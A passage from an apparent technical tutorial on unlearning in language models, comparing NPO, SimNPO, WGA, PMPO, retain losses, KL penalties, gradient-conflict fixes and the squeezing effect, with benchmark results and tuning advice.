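Both token-level methods easily beat NPO on extraction strength. Every method failed on forget quality, though NPO came closest to passing, and token-wise NPO scored no better than the model before unlearning. Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much as possible, not to match a retrained model, and they prefer WGA because it keeps more of the model's other abilities. They acknowledge that the disagreement between the two metrics needs explaining. It disappears on the smaller Phi-1.5, where WGA reaches a forget quality of 0.27 and NPO reaches 0.0004.

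NPO was also a weak baseline here. It ran for five epochs at β = 0.5, whereas Fan and colleagues reached 0.79 on the same task with the chat model by using smaller values of β and up to 20 epochs.

### Sparing the words that carry no secret

An answer in the forget set about an author's birthplace consists mostly of ordinary words that the model also needs in other text. If 35 of the answer's 40 tokens are ordinary and every token's log-probability falls by the same amount, ordinary tokens account for about 44 of every 50 nats by which the answer's log-probability falls.

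Probability weights such as WGA's do not solve this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, labelled the important tokens in TOFU's answers by hand and found that they tend to be the less likely ones in each answer. A weight that rises with probability therefore emphasises unimportant tokens. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in token-wise NPO, which gave a large weight to "his" and small weights to parts of a prize's name.

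Yang and colleagues compared the two criteria on Llama-2-7B, with 1% of the authors to forget. One run used fixed weights that favoured the labelled tokens, and the other used p/(p + 1), which shrinks as a token becomes less likely. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.092 with the fixed weights and 0.057 with the shrinking weight, while on retain data it was 0.41 and 0.39. Multiplying the two weights gave 0.065 on the forget set and 0.43 on retain data, the best retention of the three. The ranking of the two single criteria is uncertain, because the same paper reports the opposite pattern in another set of runs. Reducing the weight on tokens that are already suppressed and concentrating on important ones seem to have separate benefits.

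Zhou and colleagues either asked ChatGPT to mark the unwanted words or hid each word in turn and marked it as unwanted if DistilBERT, a small language model, failed to predict it. On TOFU, ordinary NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11 over the run, and NPO restricted to the unwanted words still reduced it by 74%. The loss on the other words also rose, although the objective did not target them.

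They therefore trained the model to keep the spared words, and lowered the unwanted words' logits instead of their probabilities:

$$L_{\text{TPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(\bar z_{\text{ref}} - \bar z)\right) - \log \pi(\text{spared words}\,|\,x)\right]$$

Here z̄ is the mean logit of the unwanted tokens under the policy, and z̄_ref is the same mean under the reference model. The loss uses logits because a model can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of all the others, which disturbs its whole output. But lowering every logit at a position by the same amount also reduces this loss, without changing any probability.

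On TOFU, with 10% of the authors to forget, the method nonetheless kept 70% of model utility and had the best forget quality of those compared, above 0.9 on Llama-2-7B-chat. On MUSE without a retain loss, however, it scored 0.00 for retained knowledge on both books and news, so sparing some words from unlearning does not replace retain data.

A newer approach learns the labels during unlearning. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define a token as specific to the forget set if the model can suppress it and still perform as well as possible on the retain data. Their objective is

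$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \sum_i z_i\,\ell_{\text{forget},i}$$

where z_i is a weight between 0 and 1 for token i. A single linear layer computes it from the model's internal activations, starting at 0.5 for every token, and training alternates between that layer and the model. Extra penalties push the weights towards 0 or 1 and their average towards a chosen share, since the layer could otherwise select everything or nothing.

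Yüce and colleagues prove that the best solution selects only forget-specific tokens if these tokens are cleanly separable from the rest and the share of tokens selected does not exceed the true share of forget-specific tokens. The proof also needs a forget loss with a lower bound, so it would not apply to plain gradient ascent. On TOFU, adding the learned weights to DPO, NPO, SimNPO and a fading form of gradient ascent improved the balance between forgetting and retention. The selection depends on retain data, so a developer who has only bad answers cannot use it.

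### Choosing a variant for a given dataset

A developer can get most of the information needed to choose the reference model and the weighting by running the starting model once over the forget set. The run should record each answer's length and the log-probability of every token.

1. **Check the length spread.** If answers are of similar length, NPO's single β treats them alike. If the longest are many times longer than the shortest, divide by length, as SimNPO does. Dividing NPO's log-ratio by length keeps the reference model and also removes most of the bias, but β then has to rise by roughly the typical number of tokens.
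2. **Check how evenly the model knows the answers.** If nearly all have a mean log-probability close to zero, equal starting weights do no harm and NPO is adequate. A wide spread favours SimNPO. If a checkpoint from before the model saw the data exists, NPO with that checkpoint as reference is better still in principle, because it separates memorised text from text that is merely easy to predict.
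3. **Look for unwanted answers with low probabilities.** If the model readily gives answers with means around −2, which is more likely in safety data, SimNPO at its usual β will ignore them. Keep the reference model or lower β.
4. **Estimate the share of ordinary words.** Mark the unwanted words in about 50 answers by hand. If they are a small minority, as with a name or date inside a sentence, label the whole set and spare the rest, or learn the weights if retain data is available. If the exact wording is the problem, as with a copyrighted page, there is little to spare, and WGA or SimNPO is simpler.
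5. **Decide what success means.** If the model should resemble one that never saw the data, the evidence on Llama-2-7B favours SimNPO over WGA. If it should simply be unable to reproduce the text, WGA has the better results and only one setting to tune.

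## Protecting other behaviour with retain data and KL penalties

A fading gradient weight limits how far a bad answer's log-probability falls, but it does not reduce how much other behaviour suffers for each nat of that fall. Suppose that, because of shared weights, lowering a bad answer by one nat also lowers a useful one by 0.2 nats. For a single example, this ratio is the same under NPO and gradient ascent because both move the weights in the same direction. NPO does less damage in this example only because it lowers the bad answer less. In the earlier one-example calculation at β = 0.1, a training time of 1,000 lowers the useful answer by 200 nats under gradient ascent and by about 11 under NPO.

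The damage also persists, because once the gradient weight has faded, nothing in the NPO loss raises the probability of the useful answer again. Raising it requires a second term in the objective.

### Three terms that protect other behaviour

Developers usually add one of the following, multiplied by a weight.

- **Retain loss.** This is ordinary next-token training on the retain set, −E_retain[log π(y|x)]. It needs prompts with good answers.
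- **KL on retain prompts.** At each token of the retain text, this penalty measures the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model. The text only supplies the positions at which to compare the two.
- **KL on the model's own answers.** The model writes answers to ordinary prompts, and the penalty compares the two distributions along those answers. It needs prompts but no written answers.

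The retain loss pulls the policy towards the retain data, which may be better or worse than the model's original outputs. A KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model, including that model's faults. The penalty's effect also depends on the direction of the divergence. KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the policy gives low probability to answers that the reference often gives, while KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference rarely gives.

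If training starts from the reference model, a KL penalty has no gradient at the first step, and its gradient grows only as the policy drifts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting imbalance in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. Their method matches the original model's outputs on retain data, so the forget gradient dominates early in training and the retain gradient dominates later. To correct for this, they multiply the forget loss by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, measured at the logits to avoid an extra backward pass.

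Evidence on which term works best is mixed. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested NPO on the news half of MUSE. Without either term, the model scored zero for knowledge of both the forgotten and the retained articles. Adding a KL penalty on retain prompts raised the score on the retained articles to 33.3, and adding a retain loss instead raised it to 38.6. But the retain loss also left more knowledge of the forgotten articles, with a score of 46.1 against 36.6 for the KL penalty. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, then undid much of the forgetting, raising both scores for forgotten knowledge above 50.

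Peleg and colleagues found the opposite ranking for retention. Methods that trained on the retain answers, including NPO, retained less than methods that matched the original model on the retain set. The methods also differed in their forget losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the protective term.

### How much retain loss NPO needs

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 while forgetting 10% of the authors in TOFU. Model utility rose throughout. To their surprise, forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, but it had fallen by the time the weight reached 5.

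They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence templates and grammar while NPO removes the facts. The resulting answers are fluent but contain the wrong names, much like those of a model that had never read about these authors. Forget quality is higher when the answers are closer to that model's. The later fall may come from NPO's shrinking share of the objective. AdamW ignores the overall scale of a loss, so raising the retain weight in effect reduces NPO's weight.

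Larger forget sets needed a larger weight on the retain loss. When 50% of the authors were to be forgotten, NPO with a retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001 at the default weight, but passed 0.05 with a weight of 5. When 90% were to be forgotten, leaving only 20 authors to retain, a weight of 12 also brought forget quality above 0.05. Model utility was above 0.55 with both of these larger weights. Zhang and colleagues evaluated at most 300 questions at a time, so the test did not become much stricter as the forget set grew.

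One likely reason for the larger weights is the greater number of updates. With a batch size of 32, a pass through the forget set takes 13 steps when it contains 10% of the data and 113 when it contains 90%, and each step can disturb the model's behaviour on the remaining authors.

### PMPO: gradient ascent held by a KL penalty

NPO changes the loss on bad answers and treats protecting other behaviour as optional. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) instead leave the loss on bad answers unbounded and rely on a KL penalty to limit its effect. Their method, preference-based MPO (PMPO), is named after an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm.

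The derivation starts from good answers. For a fixed prompt, let b(y) be the probability that a judge rejects answer y, so that 1 − b(y) is the probability that the judge prefers it. Let B be the average of b over the reference model's answers, in other words the share of them that is bad. Filtering the bad answers out of the reference model leaves the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,[1 - b(y)]}{1 - B}$$

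The policy should imitate q, which means maximising the average of log π(y) over answers drawn from q. Written out, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi(y)] = \frac{1}{1 - B}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[b(y)\log \pi(y)]\Big)$$

The second term involves only rejected answers. Let μ(y) = π_ref(y) b(y)/B be the reference model's distribution of bad answers. The second expectation is then B times the average of log π(y) under μ. The first expectation equals −KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant. Multiplying everything by (1 − B)/B and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

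$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi(y)] + \frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is the gradient ascent loss. The KL penalty comes from the objective of imitating the good answers, when those are written as all answers minus the bad ones, and was not added afterwards for safety. Since B differs between prompts and is usually unknown, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/B with a single KL weight λ, which they tune.

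For language models, they sum the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of an answer sampled from the reference model. They consider a good estimate of the KL essential when all the feedback is negative. If exact distributions are unavailable, the method needs many samples from the reference model.

### When the KL weight is large enough

Collecting the coefficient of each log π(y) shows whether the loss has a minimum:

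$$L = -\sum_y \big[\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \mu(y)\big]\log \pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

If every bracket is positive, the loss is a cross-entropy with a finite minimum where π(y) equals its bracket divided by λ − 1. If any bracket is negative, the policy can lower the loss without limit by making that answer less likely. The condition for a finite minimum is therefore λπ_ref(y) > μ(y) for every answer.

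When the bad answers come from the reference model and the labels are certain, μ(y) is π_ref(y)/B for each bad answer, and the condition becomes λ > 1/B. At λ = 1/B, the loss is still bounded, but the ideal policy gives bad answers zero probability, which a softmax can only approach. The table shows the case where half of the reference model's answers are bad.

| KL weight λ | Bracket for a bad answer, as a multiple of π_ref | Share of bad answers at the minimum |
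|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | no minimum |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | no minimum |
| 2 | 0 | 0%, approached but never reached |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% |

A higher weight makes training more stable but leaves more bad answers in place. The threshold also depends on how often the model gives bad answers. If only 1% of its answers to a prompt are bad, λ must exceed 100, so a weight copied from a task with 50% bad answers would be far too small.

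Abdolmaleki and colleagues state a weaker condition, which is λ > 1 when training on negative examples alone. This makes the brackets positive in total but doesn't guarantee that each one is positive. Their standard weight for training on negative examples alone is 2, which equals 1/B in the experiments where they label half of all samples as bad.

### Negatives the reference model would hardly ever write

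The condition fails badly when the bad answers come from somewhere else, such as another model or a human red-teamer. If a prompt has only one bad answer in the dataset, μ(y) = 1 for that answer. If the reference model gives it a probability of 10⁻²², λ would have to exceed 10²² for the condition to hold. Lowering the answer's log-probability by 1,000 nats reduces the loss by 1,000 but raises that answer's contribution to the KL penalty by only λ × 10⁻¹⁹. The penalty still protects other answers, but training on the bad answer itself is plain gradient ascent.

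The same arithmetic applies to individual tokens if a program always uses the same bad token at some position and also computes the KL there. With λ = 2, a token that had a probability of 0.6 under the reference model settles at (2 × 0.6 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.2. For a token that started at 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so its probability keeps falling toward zero.

Even an answer that the reference model did write can cause this problem if training reuses it for many epochs, because one sample then stands in for the whole distribution of bad answers. Sampling fresh answers avoids the problem on average, because a token with a probability of 0.1 then appears as a negative about a tenth as often as a token with a probability of 1, and the push on it shrinks in proportion.

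Using NPO for the first term removes the condition. As the answer becomes less likely, NPO's downward gradient shrinks until it balances the KL penalty, whose upward gradient does not shrink. On a shared prompt, this happens at a finite point for any positive λ, whereas NPO alone has no such point. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a token with a starting probability of 0.6 settles after its log-probability falls by about 8.5 nats. For the answer at 10⁻²², the balance point is about 510 nats down, too far to matter in practice, so such answers still depend on NPO's shrinking gradient to slow their fall.

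This balance requires a KL penalty on the same prompts as the bad answers. Such a penalty suits safety training, where the reference model usually has acceptable answers to keep. It works poorly for unlearning a memorized passage, because the reference model's most likely answer is the one to remove. Unlearning methods usually apply their KL penalty to retain prompts instead.

### What PMPO achieved with rejected samples

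Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested KL weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk or run. For each state, the reference policy proposed four actions. A learned value function ranked them, and the experimenters labelled the top two as preferred and the bottom two as rejected.

Learning from rejected actions alone worked only when the KL penalty's weight was above 1, and it could collapse quickly without the penalty. The weight hardly mattered when learning from preferred actions alone. When learning from both, the best results generally needed a weight above 0.5.

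By the calculation above, the loss should still have no minimum at a weight of 1.5. But Abdolmaleki and colleagues updated the reference policy every few steps, so each loss had little time to diverge. Some of their policies also sampled actions from a Gaussian distribution, which cannot make one action unlikely without changing the probability of nearby actions. The observed threshold is therefore specific to this setup, and a long run against a frozen reference may need a higher weight.

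Their robot-stacking experiment shows most clearly what rejected examples can add. It used 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them bad. A value function trained on all of them labelled the steps of the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. Imitating all 140,000 episodes kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, as a KL penalty would.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
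| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted steps | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected steps | 77 |
| Imitation, accepted and rejected steps | 93 |

Adding rejected steps to imitation more than tripled the reward, while adding accepted steps barely changed it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The dataset also meets the stability condition better than most safety datasets, because the rejected steps come from the same recordings the policy imitates.

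In the language experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model labelled two as preferred and two as rejected. Training on the rejected answers alone raised the reward, provided the KL weight was above 1. Training on both kinds was faster than training on either alone and competitive with DPO.

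This run used a single pass through the prompts with freshly sampled answers, and the method should be most stable under these conditions. The rejected answers were only the worse two of four answers, and the reward came from the same model that supplied the labels. The experiment shows that training on negatives alone can be stable, but it does not test training on a fixed file of harmful answers that the model would never have written.

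### When the two gradients conflict

A retain loss cannot help much if the forget gradient overwhelms the retain gradient. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge using gradient ascent with a retain loss. Over 100 steps, the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients averaged −0.40. At that value, with equal weights, a small step along the summed gradient worsens the retain loss whenever the forget gradient is more than 2.5 times as long as the retain gradient.

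A larger retain weight reduces the problem but weakens forgetting. Another option is to change the forget gradient's direction. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes the part of the forget gradient that points against the retain gradient. When g_f · g_r is negative, it replaces g_f with

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

*GRU* (2025) also uses the retain loss to constrain the direction of the unlearning update. Xiao and colleagues apply PCGrad to each module of the network separately. They propose SAGO as well, which uses the retain gradient for weights where the retain and forget gradients have opposite signs and the forget gradient for all other weights, so that no weight moves against the retain gradient.

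The table shows their results with NPO. The biology and cybersecurity columns give accuracy on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The last two columns come from a task in which the model had to forget 50 famous people, and the scores measure the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Method | Biology (lower is better) | MMLU | Cyber (lower is better) | MMLU | Forgotten people | Neighbouring subjects |
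|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| NPO | 27.1 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 52.9 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| NPO, retain loss | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO, retain loss, PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| NPO, retain loss, SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 41.7 |

Adding a retain loss helped little, and on the cybersecurity task the MMLU score even fell, though that model also forgot more. Changing the gradient's direction recovered most of the general knowledge. It helped much less with knowledge about the neighbours of the forgotten people, where even SAGO lost half of the original score. Changing the direction also requires computing and storing two gradients instead of one.

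Some conflicts cannot be resolved this way. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the update to a weight matrix into separate directions. It proves that, where the two gradients conflict strongly along one of them, any small step that improves one objective worsens the other. PCGrad and SAGO can only search for other directions. If the conflict comes from words that the model needs elsewhere, it is better to leave them out of the forget loss, as Yüce and colleagues do with their learned token weights.

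### Choosing retain data when the original is missing

All these methods protect only what the retain data represents. In TOFU, the retain set is exactly the rest of the fine-tuning data, but a developer who wants to remove something from a pretrained model usually lacks the original corpus or can't search it.

The common substitute combines text close to the forget set with general text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses harmless academic texts when the target is hazardous biology, along with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Xiao and colleagues used WikiText alone for hazardous knowledge. For the famous people, they used Wikipedia passages about 50 people the model was meant to remember.

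General knowledge seems relatively easy to protect, and a few dozen varied passages may be enough, at least with the unlearning method in *RA$^2$* (2026). *RA$^2$* cut the number of WikiText examples from 500 to 25, repeating them to keep the total number of training examples the same. MMLU was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25, with no steady decline in between. Results on subjects close to the forgotten one improved in some cases and worsened in others.

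Retain examples close to the forgotten topic need more care, because they teach the model where forgetting should end. Peleg and colleagues trained models to forget the Challenger disaster of 1986, using both their own detailed dataset, SUITE, and a simplified subset with only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. After NPO on the subset, the model's accuracy on other facts about the same space shuttle fell from 44% to 16%. The full dataset adds retain questions that cover facts about the shuttle, follow the same sentence pattern as the forget questions ("How many seconds after the starting gun…"), or share a word with them, such as one about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

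Using all of SUITE cut the share of facts that at least one question could still elicit after NPO from 96% to 12%. Some of that gain must come from the forget questions, which SUITE also includes in reversed form. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, average accuracy on retained questions rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. Peleg and colleagues report that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except one that edits internal activations, but in their own figures NPO's retained accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.8%.

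The work of collecting retain data is a real objection to using it. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples on four benchmarks and argues that gathering them is too slow when deletion requests arrive continuously. If time or data is short, the easiest fallback is to have the starting model answer ordinary prompts and apply a KL penalty on those answers. This needs no corpus, but it cannot teach the model anything new. Whatever the source of the retain data, the developer should search it for the facts the model is meant to forget, since a retain loss on those facts would teach them again.

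### A tuning order and what to log

Tuning starts before training, with some retain data, including close neighbours of the forget set, excluded from every loss. The learning rate and β are chosen next, with both loss weights at 1. The forget weight then stays at 1 while the retain weight varies over, say, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. SimNPO and KTO need other ranges because their forget gradients start much smaller.

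Settings are only comparable at equal forgetting, since any method can do less damage to other behaviour by forgetting less. Xiao and colleagues first match the forgetting scores as closely as possible and then compare retention. If no retain weight gives an acceptable result, it is better to add missing neighbours to the retain data before trying PCGrad or SAGO, because neither method can protect knowledge that the retain data leaves out.

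For PMPO, a reasonable starting KL weight is somewhat above 1/B, where B is the share of the starting model's answers that are bad, estimated from perhaps 20 samples per prompt. If that weight is impractically large, or the negatives don't come from the starting model, NPO is a better choice for the negative term.

Counting training steps is more useful than counting epochs, because the forget and retain sets often differ in size. When the retain set is larger, unlearning code usually pairs the two by cyclic sampling, which repeats the forget set until the retain set is used up, according to *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025). With 200 forget examples and 3,800 retain examples in equal batches, one pass through the retain set means 19 passes through the forget set.

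| Quantity to log | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean and spread of the log-ratio r on forget answers | How far each answer has fallen, and whether a few dominate |
| Loss on the held-out retain data, with neighbours separate | Damage that the training retain loss can hide |
| KL from the reference model on retain prompts | Drift in behaviour that should stay the same |
| KL from the reference model on forget prompts | How far forgetting has moved the model |
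| Lengths of the forget and retain gradients, and their cosine | Whether the forget gradient is overwhelming the retain gradient |

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the KL on forget prompts exploded under gradient ascent but grew slowly and levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. They consider the moderate value preferable, so a higher KL is not necessarily better. *GUARD* (2025) scores each forget example by the inner product of its gradient with the average retain gradient. When both are gradients of the prediction loss, the largest positive scores mark the examples whose removal will probably harm other behaviour most.

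## Signs that a training run is failing

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when training makes a bad answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. A loss on bad answers alone does not control which ones, so if a run goes wrong, the developer should check which answers gained probability.

### A four-token example

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. One gradient ascent step of size 1 on the logits adds each token's probability to its logit and subtracts 1 from the bad token's logit. If D is the bad token, the logits change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99. The table shows the probabilities after one such step against each token in turn.

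| Token pushed down | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.708 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| A | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

When the step pushes down D, only A gains probability. D loses less than 0.008, but A gains 0.083, so over 90% of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step was not meant to suppress. When the step pushes down A, all the other tokens gain, and B receives 88% of what A loses.

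B's logit rises in the first case, yet its probability falls, because A's larger rise increases the total by which the softmax divides. For a small step against token k, another token i gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$$

The sum of squares is 0.458 here. If D is the bad token, the threshold is 0.448, and only A is above it. If A is the bad token, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains probability.

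### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. For a softmax classifier, they state two guarantees about a single step. The bad token's probability falls, and the most likely of the other tokens gains. They add three trends that usually hold:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- The effect is stronger when a few tokens already hold most of the probability, as they often do in a pretrained model.
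- The effect is also stronger when the bad token was unlikely to begin with. The other tokens then lose more, and the top token gains more.

The example fits only part of the last trend. B and C lose most when the bad token is the rarest one, D, but A gains more from a step against B than from one against D. When the step is against B, 91% of A's gain comes from B itself, compared with 9% from D when the step is against D.

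To test the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer, including the preferred and rejected answers, rewordings of both, and random sentences. All of these log-probabilities fell, even those of the preferred answers, which DPO trains the model to make more likely.

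The missing probability went to the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer, given the preferred answer up to that point. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90. The top tokens need not form a sensible sentence, so the model was becoming more certain without improving.

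Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found the same rise when the preceding text was random words, which suggests that squeezing spreads beyond the prompts in the training data. He also shows DPO-trained models repeating a phrase, such as "and thank you for using me!", and argues that squeezing makes such loops more likely.

These experiments used pairs of answers, and Ren argues that training on pairs can still cause squeezing. Ren acknowledges that if the good and bad tokens follow exactly the same text and the two pushes are equally strong, the changes to all the other logits cancel, so a single step causes no squeezing. But the cancellation fails once the two answers diverge, because their later tokens follow different text. In a small experiment with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, training on random good sequences flattened the model's predictions, but adding equally strong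 pushes against random bad sequences made them more concentrated.

A loss on bad answers alone doesn't have even this partial cancellation. D2O should have some at the first token of a reply, where the anchors and the bad answer follow the same prompt.

### Why NPO does not prevent squeezing at the start

NPO gives every answer a weight of 1 at the first step, including answers that were improbable from the start.

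In the four-token example, five steps of gradient ascent against D raise A's probability to 0.97. Five steps of NPO with β = 0.1, applied to the single token, raise it to 0.95. By then D's probability has fallen below one in 100,000, but NPO still gives D a weight of about 0.65.

For a whole answer, the weight fades sooner because the log-ratio sums the drops in log-probability across all the tokens. At β = 0.1, the weight on a 100-token answer halves once its tokens' log-probabilities have dropped by an average of 0.11 nats. NPO therefore limits how long training on each bad answer squeezes the other answers, but when there are thousands of different bad answers, each one still trains at nearly full weight for a time.

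DPO also starts every pair at the same weight, including pairs whose rejected answer is already unlikely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces squeezing to these "easy" negatives and reports that DPO's fading factor often fails to suppress their gradient enough.

SimNPO avoids the problem because it gives almost no weight to answers that are already improbable. It therefore hardly lowers their probability, which is acceptable if the model would almost never write them anyway.

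### On-policy and off-policy negatives

*On-policy* negatives are bad answers that the current model would produce, usually ones the developer has just sampled from it. *Off-policy* negatives are bad answers that the current model would rarely produce, because they come from a source such as another model, a human writer or a much earlier version of the model.

Off-policy answers contain more tokens that the model rarely produces. A developer who trains on a fixed file of these answers lowers the probability of those tokens in every epoch. Answers freshly sampled from the model contain few such tokens, so training on them mostly lowers the probability of tokens the model often uses.

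On-policy sampling also lets the developer correct some side effects of suppressing bad answers. If suppressing one bad answer makes another more likely, the model soon produces the new one, and the developer can label it as bad. Training on a fixed file includes no step that makes the new answer less likely.

Fresh sampling does not remove squeezing altogether. In the row for token B, the model writes B 30% of the time, yet a step against B still lowers the probabilities of C and D. Sampling also requires a person or program to label answers throughout training, and a developer with only a file of bad answers may have neither.

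Ren and Sutherland suggest an approach for DPO that takes less compute. They first fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected answers, which makes the rejected answers likely before DPO pushes them down, and then run DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on preferred answers, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, its win rates fell to 67% and 54%.

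This approach is riskier with harmful answers, because the model first learns to give them. Using the warmed-up model as NPO's reference can also leave a bad answer more likely than it was before the warm-up. Suppose the warm-up raises the answer's log-probability by 60 nats. In the one-example calculation at β = 0.1, NPO then lowers it by only about 53 nats in a training time of 1,000. Using the model from before the warm-up as the reference avoids this.

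On-policy negatives may also teach more. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers are much more effective than other wrong answers, and that models trained with negative examples become better at telling correct answers from plausible mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with convincing reasoning. Both papers concern learning to answer correctly, so they are weaker evidence about removing memorised text or harmful replies.

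### Reinforcement learning on wrong answers alone

The best evidence for on-policy negatives comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. The negative-only version discarded the correct solutions and lowered the probability of the wrong ones, with no KL penalty.

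They compared this with training on correct solutions alone and with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use both correct and wrong solutions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on the MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC23 test sets. Each figure is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly at least once, given either one try or 256.

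| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
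| Both, correct at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one try, training on wrong solutions alone came within about one percentage point of PPO and GRPO on MATH and AMC23, and on AIME it scored between the two or above both. With 256 tries, it was ahead of both. Some of these leads are tiny, since AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, reached 94.0% on MATH with one try, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

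The model's predictions also stayed about as varied as before training, whereas training on correct solutions alone quickly made them more concentrated. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that penalising a wrong token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities. The same mechanism causes squeezing, but it helps here because the model often already favours a correct alternative. Before training, it solved 63% of the MATH problems in one try and 97% within 256 tries.

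The objective is also bounded, unlike that of gradient ascent on a fixed dataset. Averaged over the answers the model might give, the negative-only loss is the probability of a wrong answer, which cannot fall below zero. The loss for correct solutions is minus the probability of a correct answer. Since the two probabilities sum to one, the losses differ only by a constant and have the same exact gradient. The differences in the table must therefore come from how the experiment approximates that gradient, for example with eight solutions per problem and several updates on each batch.

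The program that Zhu and colleagues ran adds another limit by clipping the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the solution. At the first update, this ratio has the same gradient as the log-probability, so a rare token that appears in a solution is pushed down as strongly as under gradient ascent. But once the token's probability has fallen by 20%, clipping removes its gradient until the model writes new solutions.

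Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps on wrong solutions alone. Adding correct solutions at a weight of 0.1 prevented the decline and gave results at least as good on most measures. They tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and used only tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

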